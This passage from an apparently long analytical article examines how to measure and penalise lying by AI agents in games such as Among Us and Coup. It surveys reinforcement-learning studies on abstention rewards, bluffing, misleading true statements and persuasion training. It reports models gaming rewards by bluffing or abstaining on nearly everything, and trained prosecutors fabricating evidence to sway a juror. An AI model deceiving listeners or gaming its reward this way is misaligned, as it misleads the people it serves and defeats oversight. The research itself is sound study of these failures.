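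Penalising the share of a player's statements that are false is fairer to talkative players, but Bo can dilute the share with trivial truths. If he adds "Eli called this meeting" and eight similar remarks to his false alibi, he cuts the penalty for the lie by nine tenths. Requiring every player to answer the same few questions, such as where they were during the five ticks before the meeting, would fix the number of statements scored and make it harder to stay silent. The developer would then have to decide how to score a player who does not know the answer.

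### A neutral score for "I don't know"

Two studies of question answering tested this choice in training. Both used versions of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" also scored −1, the model would learn nothing from a group containing only wrong answers and "I don't know", because every response would have the same score. With a score of 0, the "I don't know" responses are above the group's average. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest, so training still encourages the model to answer when it can.

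The table shows how different scores for "I don't know" affected Llama 3.1 8B's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answered using retrieved web pages. Before training, it answered 48.8% correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

| Score for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
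| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral score for admitting ignorance is best. Their measure of truthfulness is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the neutral reward, so the comparison somewhat favours it. If an admission of ignorance were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score highest. The trade-off between wrong and correct answers is a better argument for the neutral score. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 reduces wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct ones by about one, while raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduces wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1.

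In a further run, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a simple rule-based checker. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the truthfulness score of −3.6 means that the model gave essentially no correct answers and said "I don't know" to nearly everything. They attribute this to the cruder signal. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a checker rejects correct answers with probability q, a model that is right with probability c gains from answering only when c(1 − q) > 1/2. With q = 0.4, it has to be at least 83% sure. Above q = 0.5, even a model that is always right does better not to answer. If this explanation is correct, the run is a real example of false positives discouraging a model from giving honest answers.

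Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability c expects c − λ(1 − c) from answering, so answering pays only if

c > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

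| λ | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost never |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | None | Always |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on competition mathematics from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined to answer 34% of the problems. With λ = 1, it gave 6.25% wrong answers and still solved 87.6%.

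Stating a penalty in the prompt had much less effect than training with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even where more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Training one model on many penalties, with the current value in its prompt, also worked poorly. Its abstention rate varied by only eight percentage points, compared with 34 across models that each trained on a single penalty. Announcing the penalty's weight before each game would therefore probably change an agent's honesty less than retraining it would.

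Both methods penalise errors whatever the speaker believed, so they would treat Ana and Bo alike. They are most relevant to Ana. If admitting uncertainty receives a neutral score, she can say "I'm not sure when Bo arrived" without penalty instead of giving the false alibi. Bo can also claim to be unsure to avoid a question, as trained agents may learn to do, but the log can at least be used to check that the engine had given him his location.

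### How training shifts the limits

Mohamadi and colleagues' model that always abstained could have earned more reward by answering. Constant abstention earns 0, while the model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.559 points a puzzle under the heavier penalty of λ = 20. Early in training with the heavier penalty, the model was presumably wrong often enough for abstaining to score better, and once it stopped answering it had no successes to learn from. The λ = 10 model almost stopped answering too. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

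Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this kind of dynamic directly in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "correct", or it can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails. A test can confirm only the "buggy" answer. The model receives a reward of b for every "correct" answer and r for every "buggy" answer whose example works. On a faulty program, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. If the model's examples work with probability s, the honest answer earns sr on average, so honesty should survive training when sr/b > 1.

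They tested this prediction in seven conditions, using small models on logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. On one logic task at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. The model's honest answers became valid more often until they earned more reward than bluffing. In a control condition that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same probability as at the start of training and whether or not they were valid, all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

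By analogy, two monitors with the same q could have different effects. If most flags on honest claims come from the agent's memory slips, the agent can lower q by being more careful, and the range of workable weights widens as it learns. If the flags are random errors by the monitor, more care changes neither q nor the range. The players in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments don't speak to each other, so this remains to be tested in a game.

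Their results are also a reason not to reward the honest answer as heavily as possible. At a ratio of 3, training on faulty programs made two code models so ready to report bugs that they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% beforehand. A large bonus for exposing the impostor might similarly lead to more accusations against innocent players.

Training worked best when it began with payoffs that clearly favoured honesty. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%. When Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with a reward given only for checked answers and then switched to the 0.92 payoffs, it ended at 78–82% honest in three runs. This suggests introducing a lying penalty by first rewarding verified true claims, then raising the penalty's weight only as honest mistakes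 become rarer.

The thresholds are also only approximate because the standard form of GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division moves the break-even point. A developer should use G/p and v/q as a guide to which weights to try, then measure how often the trained agent lies, speaks honestly and says nothing.

### Separate values for winning and lying

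Choosing the weight would be easier if a developer could change it without retraining the agent. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, did this with agents that play the card game Coup. Each player holds two hidden cards, and each card permits certain actions. A player may take an action without holding the right card, but any opponent can challenge it. If the player was lying, they lose a card. Otherwise, the challenger does. Since the program records every hand, it can identify lies without error, so p = 1 and q = 0.

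The agents learn by estimating values. For every situation s and action a, an ordinary agent of this type predicts one number, the total future reward. Keane and colleagues' agents predict four: the future reward from winning, from successful challenges, from successful lies, and from "baiting" opponents into challenging an honest move. A win is worth 10 and each of the other events is worth 1. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted sum,

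m_win Q_win(s, a) + m_challenge Q_challenge(s, a) + m_lie Q_lie(s, a) + m_bait Q_bait(s, a).

The list of weights m is called the "mask". A weight of 0 makes the agent ignore that prediction, and a negative weight makes it avoid whatever the prediction measures. With m_lie = −1 and m_win = 1, a lie that is sure to succeed must raise the chance of winning by about ten percentage points to be worth telling. This estimate ignores later lies and the discounting of later rewards.

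Keane and colleagues trained an agent with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else. They then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and played 5,000 games at each setting, with no further training. At negative weights, lies fell to nearly zero and the win rate hardly changed. With a weight of 1 on lying, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often. They found the same pattern when they let the selection of opponents adjust to each version of the agent, though the agent won fewer games overall.

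They say that giving up lying does an agent little harm because lying is advantageous in only a few situations in Coup, so the agent has to change few of its moves. In the penalty formula, this means G is usually small. G is less likely to be small for an impostor in *Among Us*, who has to account for a killing.

The opponents also could not adapt to the change. They came from a fixed pool that had trained against agents that sometimes lied. If they had learned that this player never lied, they could have stopped challenging it and inferred its cards from its actions. The player's win rate against opponents that adapted might be considerably lower.

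The lying value counts only lies that succeed, which would be unsuitable for a real penalty. A negative weight gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid lies that would work than lies an opponent would catch. In Coup, a player caught lying loses a card anyway, but in a game without that rule, the program should penalise every attempted lie.

Extending the method to language models would require changes to the method as well as a larger network. Keane and colleagues' agents are small and choose from a fixed menu of actions, with the card that each action claims specified in the program. They use no free language, so nobody has to extract a claim or decide whether a vague one is false. The method also relies on predicted values for each action, and Keane and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply it to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as GRPO does when training a language model.

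There is some evidence that rewards can also shape free conversation. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training changed how language-model agents behaved in games such as Avalon, in ways that depended on the reward. The agents learned to sway other players' votes when they were rewarded for doing so. Those rewards were for influence, though, and a penalty for lying would have to counteract them.

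## True statements that mislead

When Bo says "I was in the Lab when the meeting was called", a monitor that compares his words with the game log returns "true", and he loses no points. But Cy, Eli and Fay hear that he was in the Lab at tick 5 and infer that he was also there at tick 3, when Dee died, which leaves them further from the truth than before. To penalise him for misleading them, a developer has to measure something other than whether his sentence is true.

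### Omission, equivocation and false implication

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false in at least three ways, and Bo could use any of them at this meeting.

| Kind | What the speaker does | What Bo might say | Result of the log check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a fact that matters to the listener | "I started in the Office and finished in the Lab" | True |
| Equivocation | Speaks too vaguely to be pinned down | "I was sort of over on the Lab side" | Unverifiable, or no claim at all |
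| False implication | States a truth that invites a false conclusion | "I was in the Lab when the meeting was called" | True |

The kinds overlap, since Bo's remark about the Lab misleads only because he leaves out Storage. The log is most useful against omissions, because it shows what the speaker could have mentioned. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, makes a similar check in AmongUs-X, a text version of *Among Us* designed to measure deception. One of its scores, alibi grounding, divides the number of rooms a player both claimed and visited by the number the player claimed or visited. Bo visited three rooms and claims only the Lab, so he scores 1/3. If he claimed only a room he never entered, he would score 0.

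But an honest crew member who walked through three rooms and mentions only the last one also scores 1/3. Every account leaves something out, so a penalty for omission needs a rule about what players must disclose, such as every room they have entered since the last meeting.

False implication is harder to catch than equivocation, which shows up as a shortage of checkable claims, because a misleading sentence can be precise and true. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a conversation generated with GPT-4o-mini. A customer who wants a touchscreen asks about a laptop that doesn't have one. The sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer says this sounds like a touchscreen, and the agent talks about a "streamlined interface" without answering. By the end, the customer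 believes the laptop has all five features under discussion, although it lacks three of them. A model that judged the agent's replies one by one classified none of them as deceptive.

### How often agents equivocate

Milkowski and Weninger had Gemini sort the deceptive utterances in their 1,100 games of *Among Us* into falsification (stating something known to be false), concealment (withholding relevant facts) and equivocation. Their example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

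Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to classify. The mix of types did not differ reliably between games won and lost (p = 0.22). In a regression on the outcome, equivocation had an odds ratio of 1.00, so an additional equivocal remark left the odds of winning unchanged.

Equivocation rose with the number of ejections in a game (rank correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. But a game with more ejections also has more meetings and more speech, so the correlation may only reflect the length of the game.

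The 91.2% probably overstates how much the agents were trying to mislead. The categories the paper lists include none for honest speech, so Gemini may have labelled some harmless remarks as equivocation. The two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on only 73% of them. If both had labelled 91% of the sample as equivocation, they would have agreed on at least 82%, so at least one must have used the other labels more often than Gemini did overall. Gemini agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

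The agents also said little that anybody could check. In a separate classification, Gemini labelled 98% of utterances as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Only 1.7% of the impostors' utterances and 0.5% of the crew's were mainly statements of fact. These labels were less stable, with three runs of the classifier agreeing fully on only 41% of utterances. Still, they suggest that falsification was rare partly because the agents seldom asserted anything. The newer models in QUACK asserted far more than these copies of Llama 3.2, and often falsely, so vagueness may not be the main problem when a developer starts training a current model.

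### Deceiving through movement

Bo's remark is true only because he walked to the Lab at tick 4. An agent that loses points for false statements but not for movements has a reason to go somewhere just so that it can later give a true alibi.

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of *Among Us* in the three-dimensional world of the video game Minecraft, because text-only games represent movement crudely. Eight agents play, two of them as impostors, using models that process images as well as text. The researchers used 48 recorded games to list 23 kinds of deceptive act. Eleven involve no speech, including pretending to do a task, stalking a victim, waiting until there are no witnesses, fleeing after a killing and leaving a body unreported. A language model then labelled the acts in each game, and its labels agreed with human labels nearly as well as two people's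 labels agreed with each other.

Over 192 games, these are some of the correlations between the number of times an act occurred and an impostor win:

| Act | Channel | Correlation with an impostor win |
|---|---|---|
| Killing when no witness is near | Movement | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a killing | Movement | +0.41 |
| Leaving a body unreported | Movement | +0.27 |
| Accusing the accuser | Speech | +0.16 |
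| Inventing an alibi | Speech | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | Movement | −0.07 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that movement contributes more to winning than speech does. The top two rows, killing discreetly and fleeing from a killing, are weak evidence for this because both require a kill, and impostors win by killing unless time runs out. Ahn and colleagues also warn that some of these acts may reflect competent play rather than deception. The evidence on faked tasks is mixed. In a second experiment, the three models with the most impostor wins faked 12.6 tasks a game, compared with 1.9 for the three with the fewest, but this covers only six models.

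The agents also depended on a text description of the whole map. When impostors had only a first-person view, they made no kills in ten games.

A faked task is easy to detect in a game log, since the player stands at the task without making progress. Deciding what to do about it is harder, because the impostor has made no claim and pretending to work is part of the role. A developer who wants only honest speech can ignore the act and penalise the later statement "I was doing a task in the Lab". In the Minecraft harness, impostors attach a private line to many of their actions saying what the action is for. For less obvious acts, this line is useful evidence of purpose, as a saved plan would be.

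### Scoring what the listener believes

Instead of classifying what the speaker did, a monitor can measure what happened to the listener. Abdulhai and colleagues call their measure belief misalignment. It requires a list of facts with known answers and a record of what the listener believes about each:

B = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

Here φ is the list of true answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The listener's beliefs are b₀ before the speaker's first utterance and bₙ after the speaker's n-th. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. When every belief is a yes or no, B is the number of wrong beliefs at the end minus the number at the start, divided by the number of utterances. A positive B means the listener ended up further from the truth.

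In one published example, a seller describes a house to a buyer who assumes at first that it has everything. A language model reads the conversation and estimates the buyer's beliefs at each step.

| Feature | Truth | Before | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Garage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet neighbourhood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Basement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
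| Backyard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrong beliefs** | | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67, so the seller has informed the buyer. (The printed conversation contains only two replies from the seller. Dividing by two would give −1.)

Another seller could say nothing false and still score badly. Suppose the buyer starts with one wrong belief, about the garage. When the buyer asks about it, the seller says parking is never a problem here. When the buyer asks about a basement, the seller says there is plenty of storage. Both answers may be true. If the buyer concludes that the house has a garage and a basement, the number of wrong beliefs rises from one to two, and the score is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5.

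The measure is worse at detecting omissions. If the seller never mentions the garage, the buyer's false belief doesn't change, so it adds nothing to the score, even if the seller kept quiet on purpose.

A developer could replace the number of flagged claims in the penalty formula with B. Because B can be negative, subtracting it would also reward the speaker for correcting a listener's mistakes, which the penalty on flagged claims doesn't do.

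### Agreement with human judgement

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether the score matches what people consider deceptive. They had 20 annotators rate 60 conversations from 1 to 5, with 15 conversations from each of four tasks: selling a house, giving nutritional advice, raising money for a charity and dividing a set of items. They then compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with human ratings |
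|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Movement of beliefs in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Utterances that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Utterances that a model judges deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's 1-to-5 rating of each utterance | 0.584 |

The sample is only sixty conversations. If each is an independent observation, the 95% interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.42 to 0.75 for the falsehood count. Belief misalignment's advantage over counting falsehoods is probably real, but its small lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance, even though deceptive regret is a poor measure in principle. It gives the honest seller in the table a high score because the seller changes the buyer's mind so often.

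The 0.609 also comes from a language model that knew the facts and had to decide whether each utterance was deliberately false, so it combines errors about truth with errors about intention and is not the result a log checker would get.

### Training a seller to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the seller on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested it on 2,400 others. They began with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce existing conversations. They then trained some versions further with KTO, REINFORCE or PPO, which make high-scoring replies more likely. The table gives all the published results, with belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

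| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before any of this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B Instruct, prompted to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, prompted to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Supervised training | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training, filtered data | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
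| KTO, belief misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, belief misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, belief misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result compares the PPO seller with Llama 8B Instruct. Belief misalignment falls from 0.49 to 0.11, or 77.6%, and task reward falls from 0.53 to 0.40. That is a loss of about a quarter of the task reward, though the paper describes the result as "without significant sacrifice to task performance". The loss is unlikely to be due to chance if the averages cover anything like 2,400 test examples. The reported standard deviations (0.21 and 0.26) are larger than the loss, but they measure how much conversations vary, not how uncertain the averages are.

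The PPO seller also seems never to have been trained on task reward. The paper describes a reward that combines task success with a penalty for deception, but the best run is labelled "PPO-min-deception", and the table's caption gives its reward as belief misalignment. Only one run, which used KTO, has a label that includes both aims. The best result therefore shows that training can make a seller mislead a model listener less when sales aren't rewarded. A developer who wants an agent to win honestly needs to know what happens when both aims are rewarded. In the one run that did this, misalignment fell to 0.29.

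The seller lost a quarter of its task reward, but the results don't establish that honesty was the cause. All five runs that went beyond supervised training ended between 0.39 and 0.41, whatever they were rewarding. These include the KTO run trained on task reward alone, which fell to 0.40, so something in the procedure itself may have hurt performance. PPO runs with task reward alone and with both rewards would help separate the two effects. Until then, the supervised model trained on filtered data looks like the best compromise in the table because it cut misalignment to 0.25 and kept nearly all the task reward.

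The 77.6% reduction is also hard to interpret, because a score of 0 on the rescaled measure doesn't mean "no deception". Abdulhai and colleagues say that raw scores for the house generally run from −1 to 0.5. If they rescaled that range linearly to run from 0 to 1, a seller who left the buyer's beliefs no more or less accurate would score 0.67. On that assumption, Llama 8B Instruct, at 0.49, was already bringing buyers closer to the truth on average, with a raw score of about −0.27, and the PPO seller did so faster, at about −0.84. The PPO seller still improved, but the figure doesn't mean that it deceived buyers 77.6% less often.

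### When the listener is the problem

A speaker doesn't fully control what a listener concludes. Suppose two listeners both assign a probability of 0.5 to a false proposition. After the same evasive remark, a credulous listener moves to 0.9 and a sceptical one to 0.6. The speaker's penalty is four times as large in the first case, although the words and the intention are the same. A deceptive remark that nobody believes receives no penalty.

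The score depends on the listener, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. They say that their listener is rational and so avoids the problem, but their published examples suggest otherwise. In the table for the house, the buyer stops believing that the house has a backyard after a reply that never mentions it, and then stops believing that the neighbourhood is quiet even though the seller has just said it is. The buyer corrects both errors before the conversation ends, so they don't affect the score.

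Errors by the listener model, which estimates the patient's beliefs, affect the result in the nutrition example. A nutritionist talks to a patient who begins with five correct beliefs about what boosts energy and ends with two wrong ones. Abdulhai and colleagues blame a hedged remark about giving up carbohydrates, which does boost energy in this version of the task. But the listener model had already dropped that belief at the first update, when the nutritionist had talked only about protein. The other wrong belief is that exercise doesn't help, although the nutritionist called it one of the most effective methods. At the first update, the model's five answers exactly matched the patient's list of preferences, so it seems to have recorded what the patient was willing to do instead of what the patient believed.

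The charity example is worse for the measure, because it is supposed to show that belief misalignment detects omissions. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the team that the donor imagines. The donor was wrong on both points from the start, so neither contributes to the score of 0.25, which comes entirely from two other changes in the donor's beliefs. The donor comes to believe, falsely, that the charity has high administrative costs, and stops believing in a planned community kitchen that the worker has described truthfully in almost every reply. Training on this score would penalise the worker for those two changes rather than for the omissions.

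Another result suggests that errors like these don't reliably average out over thousands of conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues prompted eight models either to lie or to be honest about the house. Five had higher belief misalignment when told to be honest, two had lower, and one had the same. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the scores were 0.75 with the honest prompt and 0.47 with the instruction to lie. The researchers suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie and that models told to be truthful may overcompensate. They may be right, but a fault in the measure would produce the same pattern. Reading a sample of what these sellers said would be a good way to check.

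The house task also excludes the kind of inference that makes Bo's remark misleading, which relies on a connection between where he was at tick 5 and where he was at tick 3. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to conclude that it has many bedrooms. They left such connections between features out of the experiment because people would find those conversations hard to rate.

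### Asking the players themselves

In a game, the listeners are agents, so a developer can ask them what they believe, which is better than having a separate model guess. In AmongUs-X, every surviving player answers the same questions before anybody speaks at a meeting and again just before the vote. Each player states the probability that each other player is an impostor, and how likely it is to vote for each of them. If a model's next-word probabilities are available, the program also prompts it with "Is this player the impostor?" and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

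Mirakhor scores an impostor's deception by the average fall in the crew's suspicion:

ΔS = (1/m) Σⱼ (bⱼ,before − bⱼ,after)

where m is the number of surviving crew members and bⱼ is the probability that crew member j assigns to the impostor's guilt. Suppose that Ana, Cy, Eli and Fay each start at 0.25 for Bo and end at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15. The average fall is 0.10, so Bo has gained from the meeting even if every sentence he spoke was true.

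The benchmark covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. When models played against copies of themselves, every model's impostors were on average suspected more after meetings than before. When different models played each other, an impostor's rating, which depends on results, correlated only weakly with ΔS (0.22), compared with 0.47 for a score that combines kills with survival. This fits Milkowski and Weninger's finding that deceptive talk had little connection with winning.

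The impostors' talk may still have helped them. Suspicion of an impostor should rise during a meeting simply because the crew share what they saw, and it might have risen further if the impostor had stayed silent. AmongUs-X gives impostors an alibi and a choice of three lies, but it also helps the crew by marking some claims in listeners' prompts as lies when players' recorded positions contradict them. These warnings make false alibis riskier than in an ordinary game, while a true but misleading remark would not trigger one.

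For training, ΔS has the same weakness as belief misalignment, because it doesn't separate one speaker's effect from everything else at the meeting. When Ana's honest mistake gives Bo an alibi, ΔS credits him with the resulting fall in suspicion. A penalty based on questions about guilt can also punish true statements. If Fay says that she was in the Workshop, next door to Storage, the others may suspect her more. Her accurate report of her position would then have moved their beliefs about her role away from the truth.

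Questions about positions would avoid Fay's problem, since the log contains the answers. The developer could ask Cy how likely it is that Bo was in the Lab at tick 3, then ask the same question of a copy of Cy that has read the meeting transcript without Bo's remark. If Cy answers 0.6 and the copy answers 0.3, the remark accounts for 0.3 of the error, and the rest comes from Ana and Cy's own guesses. The comparison is cleanest immediately after Bo speaks, because later replies to the remark would remain in the copy's transcript.

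## The pull between persuading and being honest

If Bo's reward depends on the vote, he gets the same reward whether Cy spares him because of something true or something false. The same is true of any reward based on votes, sales or changed minds. Let b be the probability that a listener assigns to what the speaker wants believed. A reward for persuasion is then b_after − b_before, which, like the reward for winning, has no term for truth. Training on this reward makes an agent more truthful if the truth persuades best, but teaches it to invent sightings if those persuade better. The effect of a lying penalty therefore depends partly on how readily listeners believe what they hear.

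### Talk that costs nothing

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The receiver gets a message from the sender, then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message costs nothing, whatever its content. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it.

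In equilibrium, the sender is deliberately vague, dividing the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reporting only which one contains the truth. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to estimate it accurately, while the seller wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The buyer can't trust an exact figure, because a seller whose item's quality is 0.5 would say 0.6, but a statement that the quality is above or below 0.3 is credible. The buyer then estimates 0.65 if told it is above and 0.15 if told it is below, the midpoints of the two intervals. A seller with quality 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every other seller prefers the estimate for the true interval. If the seller wanted an estimate 0.25 too high, no such dividing line would exist, and the buyer would learn nothing.

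Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike. (Part of their proof that equilibria exist in their model was wrong, but Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it.) In *Among Us*, Cy could therefore believe Ana and ignore Bo if he knew that Ana shared his goal and Bo didn't.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) models a sender who is penalised for misrepresenting the facts. Senders in this model still exaggerate, almost always claiming to be of a higher type than they would if the receiver knew the truth. The paper's introduction contrasts cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, with older work in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. An agent with a lying penalty is between these two cases. If the penalty is very small, it should make little difference.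 Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the penalty for misreporting shrinks.

### A seller and a sceptical buyer

A small model shows what a penalty can do between those extremes. A seller knows whether an item is good, but the buyer knows only that 30% of items are. Buying gives the buyer +1 if the item is good and −1 if it is bad. Without useful information from the seller, the buyer would lose 0.4 on average by buying, and so refuses. The seller gets 1 from any sale. The seller says "good" or "bad", and lying reduces the seller's payoff by c. For a monitored agent, c is the weight of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the monitor flags the lie.

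Suppose c is between 0 and 1. Sellers of good items say "good". If the buyer always bought on hearing that, every seller of a bad item would lie, because a sale is worth more than c. The claim would then carry no information, and the buyer would stop buying. But if the buyer never bought, nobody would pay c for a useless lie, so "good" would always be true and the buyer ought to start buying again. In the only equilibrium, both the buyer and the sellers of bad items are indifferent:

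- Let x be the share of bad-item sellers who lie. The buyer is indifferent when a claim of "good" is as likely to be true as false, so 0.3 = 0.7x and x = 3/7, or about 43%.
- Let b be the probability that the buyer believes the claim enough to buy. A seller with a bad item is indifferent when b − c = 0, so b = c.

The cost of lying does not affect how many sellers lie. It affects how often the buyer acts on what they say.

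| Buyer | Cost of a lie | Bad-item sellers who lie | Buyer buys after "good" | Good items sold, per 100 items | Bad items sold, per 100 items | Buyer's average payoff per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.2 | 43% | 20% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 0.5 | 43% | 50% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 0.9 | 43% | 90% | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 1.1 | 0% | 100% | 30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Believes everything | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 30 | 70 | −0.40 |
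| Believes everything | 1.1 | 0% | 100% | 30 | 0 | +0.30 |

Raising the penalty for lying, c, from 0.2 to 0.9 makes claims more credible without reducing the number of lies, so successful lies rise from 6 to 27 per 100 items. Honest sellers gain because they sell more good items. The buyer gains nothing until c passes 1, when lying stops. The change would be more gradual in real training because the gain from a lie varies between conversations.

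The model also complicates the earlier rule that the weight w must exceed G/p, where G is the agent's gain from lying and p is the probability of a flag. Here G is b, which rises with the penalty because a heavier penalty makes buyers more trusting. A developer who measured the gain at c = 0.2 would find that a lie raises the chance of a sale by only 0.2, but a slightly heavier penalty would not stop the lying, because the gain would grow to match. The weight has to exceed 1/p, where 1 is the full value of being believed.

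A buyer who believes everything never adjusts, so every seller of a bad item lies until c reaches 1. The sceptical buyer also makes bad purchases, but is not deceived in the same way because they know that half of all claims are false. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) treat deception as creating false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, and point out that traditional equilibrium analysis does not allow for such beliefs. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people varied in how shrewdly they responded to the same message.

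Whether the listener learns determines which buyer is the better comparison. In most of the experiments with language models, the developer trains the speaker against a fixed listener that gets no feedback on how often it was fooled, so the listener is closer to the buyer who believes everything.

### Training a prosecutor to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade a juror. The games are based on criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and each has a fixed list of evidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and makes three arguments. A larger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and reports after each argument how likely it is to convict. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct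 formatting. The prosecutor should use only the listed evidence, so an auditing model can look for claims that have no basis in the list, which takes the place of the game log used elsewhere.

Training ran for 100 steps on 1,121 games, with 100 more held back for testing. Against a stubborn juror, whose belief starts at 0.1, the average rise in belief increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained prosecutors brought the juror's belief to about 0.96 on average, which means the juror was close to certain in almost every game, though the evidence is very unlikely to have been that strong every time.

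How often the 4B prosecutor fabricated something also depended on how hard the juror was to persuade. It did so in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, who starts at 0.5, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The fabrication also carried over to the house sales and nutrition advice tasks that Abdulhai and colleagues designed, although this training included neither.

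Both honest and dishonest arguments could persuade. Wei and colleagues sorted persuasive strategies into 31 acceptable kinds and 11 "misaligned" ones, such as false information, misrepresentation and coercive pressure to change one's mind. Across 8,800 conversations, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt, the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift in belief included several misaligned ones and some acceptable ones, such as appeals to logic. Persuasive arguments are rewarded whether or not they are honest, and training reinforces whichever the model finds first. The same model plays the juror and labels the strategies, which weakens the audit because the model may also fail to label a fabrication that is subtle enough to convince it as the juror.

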